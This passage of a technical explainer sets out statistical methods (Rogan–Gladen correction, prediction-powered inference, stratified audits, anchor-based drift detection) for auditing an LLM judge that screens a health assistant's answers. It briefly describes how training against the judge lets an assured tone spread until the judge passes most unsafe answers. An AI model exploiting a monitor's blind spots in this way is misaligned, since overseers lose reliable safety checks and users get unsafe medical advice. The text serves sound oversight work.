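In the workload example, the 1,000 escalated answers included 25 of the 50 unsafe ones that the judge had passed. The other 25 were among the 8,075 answers that it passed confidently and nobody read. The escalated cases contain no information about how many unsafe answers are in that second group. The physicians' queue would look the same if the group held 250 unsafe answers instead of 25.

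Reading the rejected answers as well doesn't solve the problem. Suppose physicians read all 925 rejected answers and the 1,000 escalated ones, and make no mistakes. They find 475 unsafe answers, 25 of which the judge had passed, so its rate of wrong acceptance appears to be 25 / 475, or 5.3%, when the true rate is 10%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the result of a test affects who gets a second, better test.

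People therefore have to label a random sample of the verdicts that the system accepted without review. A small sample can't measure a low error rate precisely, though it can reveal a large failure. With 25 unsafe answers among 8,075, a sample of 300 would contain about one. If the physicians found none, up to 1% of the group, or about 80 answers, could still be unsafe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read more than 900. But with 250 unsafe answers in the group, a sample of 300 would contain about nine, and the physicians would almost certainly notice.

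### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Labelled samples also allow the developer to correct the judge's overall figures. The judge rejects 9.25% of the answers, although only 5% are unsafe. It rejects 90% of the unsafe answers and 5% of the safe ones, so if *u* is the unsafe share,

share rejected = 0.90u + 0.05(1 − u) = 0.05 + 0.85u.

Solving for *u* gives

u = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05.

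Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

In practice, the developer has to estimate both error rates, which makes the corrected share less certain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance. In the notation used here, it is

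[s(1 − s) / n + (1 − u)² r(1 − r) / m₀ + u² a(1 − a) / m₁] / J².

The judge has rejected a share *s* of *n* answers. The developer has estimated the rate of wrong rejection, *r*, from m₀ safe answers and the rate of wrong acceptance, *a*, from m₁ unsafe ones.

Suppose physicians label 500 random answers, 25 of them unsafe, and the judge has read so many others that the first term is negligible. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then 1.17 percentage points. About nine tenths of the variance comes from estimating the rate of wrong rejection, because nearly all answers are safe. Labelling 250 safe and 250 unsafe answers instead would raise the standard error to 1.54 points, although it would measure the rate of wrong acceptance much more precisely. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to choose the split.

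With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible or imprecise estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points, while the main rater's labels gave a difference of 7.0 points. There were only 48 labelled cases per condition, and the interval around the corrected difference included zero.

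### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels without estimating the two error rates separately. Count an unsafe label or a rejection as 1 and a safe label or a pass as 0. The estimate is

judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers.

Suppose physicians find 28 unsafe answers in a random sample of 500, and the judge rejects 50 of the same 500. The average difference is 5.6% − 10.0%, or −4.4 points. The estimate is therefore 9.25% − 4.4 points = 4.85%.

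Whether this beats ignoring the judge depends on how much the difference varies from answer to answer. From the physicians' labels alone, the standard error would be

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) = 0.97 points.

The judge is wrong on 5.25% of answers. On those the difference is 1 or −1, and on the rest it is 0. Its average is −0.0425, so its variance is 0.0525 − 0.0425² = 0.0507. With a very large set of judged answers, the standard error is

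√(0.0507 / 500) = 1.01 points.

The plain version doesn't improve the estimate here because the judge makes 525 errors in 10,000 answers, while only 500 answers are unsafe. Subtracting the judge's verdict therefore adds slightly more variation than it removes. If half of the answers were unsafe, the same judge would cut the standard error from 2.24 to 1.22 percentage points.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

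human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers).

A weight of 1 gives the plain version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight, which is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example it is

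λ = 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.0925) / (0.0925 × 0.9075) = 0.0404 / 0.0839 = 0.48.

This reduces the variance per label from 0.0475 to 0.0475 − 0.0404² / 0.0839 = 0.0281, and the standard error to √(0.0281 / 500) = 0.75 points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 850 human labels to be as precise. In the sample with 28 unsafe answers, the tuned estimate is 5.6% + 0.48 × (9.25% − 10.0%) = 5.24%. The judge rejected a larger share of the sample than it usually does, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average, and the tuned estimate corrects for part of this.

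Chen and colleagues also prove that even the plain version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. But both the plain and tuned versions need labels from the same population as the judged answers. Suppose the unsafe share doubles to 10%, so that the judge now rejects 13.5% of answers, and the developer reuses the old labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct 10% if the judge's two error rates have not changed. The plain version gives 9.25% and the tuned one about 7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

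Training against the judge removes that advantage because it changes the error rates. In the earlier example, an assured tone spread until the judge passed 80% of unsafe answers. The judge would then reject only 5.75% of all answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates would give an unsafe share of 0.9%, although the true share would still be 5%. The developer needs new human labels to detect this error.

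### Comparing two systems

If the judge's error rates differ between two assistants, it can rank the less safe one as safer. Suppose assistant A gives 5% unsafe answers and assistant B gives 8%, but B writes more confidently and the judge passes half of its unsafe answers. The judge rejects 9.25% of A's answers and 8.6% of B's, so B looks safer. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 5% for A and 4.2% for B. This correction divides the difference by J, which widens the gap and makes the wrong conclusion look stronger.

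In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same reversal in real data. The judge read two models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without their final answers, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used true labels from the answer key for a random third of the questions. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

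| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

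On biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the size. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method copes well with such a poor judge. However, much of the overestimate may come from an unlucky choice of labelled questions, because PPI++ gives a very poor judge almost no weight and so mostly repeats the result on those questions. When Fiedler tested a second judge with the same labelled questions, the overestimate was nearly the same.

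Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still gave a confident but wrong result. Sharing can fail even when J is identical, because systems with the same J can have different error rates. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of B's unsafe answers and wrongly rejected 10% of its safe ones, J would be 0.85, as it is for A. If 5% of B's answers were unsafe, correcting with A's error rates would give an estimate of 10.9%. The developer should therefore compare the two systems on each error rate separately.

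This requires labels from every system, which researchers don't always have. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an LLM judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers measured its error rates on a set that contained no pairs of two human comments, then used those rates for human pairs too. They call the assumption that the rates hold for human pairs plausible but untested.

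### When judge scores cannot settle a ranking

Without human labels, even an unlimited number of verdicts may not determine the right ranking of systems. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when the ranking can be recovered. If there are only two possible scores, it is enough that the judge beats guessing and has the same error rates on every system, but these conditions are not sufficient when there are three or more possible scores.

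Suppose a judge scores two assistants from 1 to 3.

| | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 | True average if the judge is always right | True average if the judge gives a 3 to one in five answers that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 10% | 64% | 26% | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Assistant B | 28% | 32% | 40% | 2.12 | 2.04 |

Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and the judge treats both assistants alike in each. Assistant A is better under the first explanation, and assistant B is better under the second. Collecting more scores can't show which explanation is true, but human labels on some of the 3s could.

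Vossler and colleagues propose a sensitivity analysis for rankings made without labels. They fit a statistical model that allows for judge errors, then vary how much those errors may differ between systems. On three of five benchmarks the ranking barely changed, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and new rankings. The correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, the source of Fiedler's questions, and to 0.86 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH.

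They also checked how often 95% intervals for a system's rank contained its true rank. Intervals from the usual bootstrap method, which resamples the questions but treats the judge's scores as correct, contained the true rank 47% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 37% on Omni-MATH. Intervals that accounted for uncertainty about the judge contained it 100% and 74% of the time. The Omni-MATH comparison is weaker because its "true" ranks came from an LLM judge with a reference answer. If a ranking changes under reasonable assumptions about the judge, the developer should collect human labels or report that the order is uncertain.

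### Choosing the audit sample

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a regular audit at Netflix, where LLM judges screen short messages about why a viewer might like a title. Each week of the company's experiments, people rated about 300 messages, including some the judges had passed at once, some they had passed after revision and some they had rejected. The researchers kept the proportions fixed so that they could compare weeks, and they included extra messages about new titles. At least three people rated each message, and the majority decided.

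The health developer could likewise oversample answers that might do serious harm. Suppose 500 of the 8,075 unread answers concern medicines in pregnancy and include 15 of the 25 unsafe ones. A random sample of 300 unread answers would contain about 19 of these 500, and probably none of the 19 would be unsafe. If the developer instead samples 150 from this group and 150 from the rest, physicians can expect to find four or five unsafe answers about pregnancy.

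The developer then has to weight the results. Each sampled answer about pregnancy represents 500 / 150 = 3.3 answers, and each of the others represents 7,575 / 150 = 50.5. If physicians find four unsafe answers about pregnancy and none elsewhere, the estimate is 4 × 3.3, or about 13 unsafe answers. Without weights, four unsafe answers in a sample of 300 would give an estimate of 108. The weighted estimate is still rough, since finding a single unsafe answer in the sample from the larger group would add about 50.

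To measure the whole system's error, auditors also need to sample the answers that physicians approved. In the example, these include five more unsafe answers, which brings the total to 30 of the roughly 9,000 that reach users, or about 0.3%. Auditors can sample rejected answers to estimate how many safe ones the system withholds.

The weights work only if the developer knows each answer's chance of selection. If earlier results determine which answers people label next, the standard formulas may not apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to rankings that use labels collected this way.

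### Detecting drift

Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each human rater with the majority label, and raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters catch 89%, 92% and 95% of the bad messages, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 3 points and the judge must catch at least 86%. This limit falls in weeks when people also find the cases hard, or when one rater is careless. A standard deviation from three people is also imprecise, so a developer of health software should add a fixed minimum.

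The judges stayed within these limits throughout a five-week test, so the planned retraining never took place and its value in live use is unknown. In the weekly reading, reviewers noticed recurring problems that the agreement figures didn't show, such as misleading comparisons between stand-up comedy specials, and experts revised the written rules in response.

When results get worse, the developer needs to know whether the assistant, the judge or the questions have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, at regular intervals. Since the answers and their labels never change, a shift in the scores must come from the judge.

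Testing after every new score whether the judge has changed creates many chances for a false alarm. In Li's experiments, a common test with a 5% error level, repeated this way, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead treats monitoring as a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance that the initial stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. With a slightly looser limit, this method gave false alarms in 3% of runs.

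The number of anchors affects how reliably the method detects a change of judge. Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which tended to give slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

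Anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge is getting a new kind of answer wrong. *PromptOps* (2026) also calls this judge drift, because the judge's agreement with people falls even though the judge hasn't changed. The developer therefore needs both the anchors and fresh random samples.

| Old anchors | Fresh random sample | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shift | Agreement with people falls | The judge or its prompt has changed | Restore the previous version |
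| No shift | Agreement with people falls | New kinds of answer, or an exploited weakness | Send those answers to people and repair the judge |
| No shift | Agreement holds, but more answers are unsafe | The assistant has become worse | Restore or repair the assistant |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and pausing or reverting the change if reliability drops materially.

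### When to retrain or suspend

A repeated error that the judge makes confidently is a reason to retrain it or revise its criteria, even if its overall error rate is acceptable. In the *PromptOps* experiments, revising the judge's prompt could restore performance after drift, but the best method and timing depended on the judge and the cost. Netflix requires a person to approve new criteria and keeps the old ones in case the change makes things worse. After any such change, the developer has to remeasure the judge's error rates and anchor scores.

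To set a rule for suspending the system, the developer has to choose a limit on the failure rate and decide who bears the burden of proof. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests that start by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, so the developer has to show that it is lower. Suppose the limit is 1% of unread answers. With 300 labels, the system can continue only if physicians find no unsafe answers. Even at the true rate of 0.31%, this rule would suspend the system about 61% of the time. With 1,000 labels, which take about 67 hours of reading, the system can continue with up to four unsafe answers and would be suspended about 20% of the time.

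The opposite rule suspends the system only when the audit shows that the rate is above 1%. With 300 labels, suspension takes seven unsafe answers, so a system with a true rate of 2% would keep running about 60% of the time. The stricter rule suits a decision to launch or restart, if the developer can pay for enough labels. The looser one is more practical for weekly monitoring, but one answer that could kill someone should be enough to suspend that topic without a statistical test. Before restarting, the developer should audit a new random sample.
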